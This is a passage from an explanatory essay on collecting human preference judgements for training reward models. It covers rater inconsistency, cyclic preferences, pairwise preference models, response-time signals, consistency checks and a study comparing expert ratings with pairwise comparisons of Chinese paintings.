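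A bidder who gives a wrong value may pay too much or lose the items. A rater usually gets the same pay whatever the answer, and someone else will use the resulting model, so the rater must guess what that person wants. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), outside assessors judged how satisfied users had been with their searches. Letting the assessors revise their judgements hardly improved their agreement with the users, and sometimes reduced it slightly.

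Users may also want things an outsider wouldn't expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the answer that drew on their personal information 38.7% of the time and the one that didn't 41.9% of the time. When the model was instructed to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. AI judges favoured the personalised answers much more often than the users did. A language model that could see the stored information predicted 59.6% of the users' clear preferences, while a model trained on other users' choices predicted 72.8%.

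However, people can be inconsistent even when they judge for themselves. These participants were choosing answers to their own questions, and the students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's last experiment were playing for real money.

### Preference models without a reward

If no single reward fits, a developer can train a model to predict the probability that one response beats another, without giving either a score. Such a model can represent cycles. The developer then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three raters with the cyclic majority, this policy produces each response a third of the time. In Xing's three-response example, it always produces A, because A wins a majority against each of the others.

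Giving up the reward means asking more questions. With a ranking, the answers "A beats B" and "B beats C" imply that A beats C, but if cycles are possible, the developer has to ask about A and C separately. For 1,024 outcomes with arbitrary preferences, the developer would have to learn about all 523,776 pairs, whereas a reward needs only 1,023 numbers once its zero point is fixed. A neural network can generalise from fewer pairs, but only if the preferences have some structure it can learn.

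Using the model can also take more computation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that for early models of this kind, the work of ranking K responses grew with the square of K. Ranking 16 responses this way means evaluating 120 pairs instead of computing 16 scores.

This approach also does not correct for inattention. Xing notes that such a model may learn exactly how often people choose each response and still not show which one they would prefer after careful thought. If most raters overlook the dangerous dose, an accurate model of their choices will reproduce their error.

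### Getting more from each judgement

Response times could help to separate close pairs from clear ones. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to say which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Unlike a question about preferences, this task has a correct answer, and the experimenters knew the true difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. That is still very little per answer, but platforms could easily record response times.

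The participants' sensitivity to the same difference also varied by a factor of six, so pooling answers from several people mixes very different values of β. Each extra second a participant looked at an option was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, though this may be partly because people look longer at an option they are about to choose.

It is uncertain how well this would work for text, because someone who misses an error may answer as quickly as someone who sees a clear difference. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes how to collect suitable data by recording where people look and point about ten times a second while they read responses and then rate or compare them.

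Developers can also make important differences easier to notice, for example by having software check facts or highlight where two responses disagree. The number of answers needed is inversely proportional to the square of attention, β, so doubling β would cut it to a quarter. But a tool can introduce a new default if raters start to accept whatever it highlights.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checks from survey research for questions on which a rater may have no opinion. These include repeating some questions in a later session, changing the wording and randomising the order. A developer could then exclude answers that fail every check and give less weight to those that are partly consistent.

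Despite these problems, comparisons may still be more consistent than ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge the same 150 Chinese paintings on the same criteria in both ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts agreed more closely when using comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and criterion.

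The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of comparisons remained when they used equal numbers of each. Equal numbers may not mean equal effort, since ratings and comparisons cover different numbers of paintings.

The ratings were still useful for setting the scale. Zhao and colleagues converted the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 with two different methods, one based on the Bradley–Terry model. The two methods' scores differed by 0.28 on average, but by 0.16 when paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on served as fixed points.
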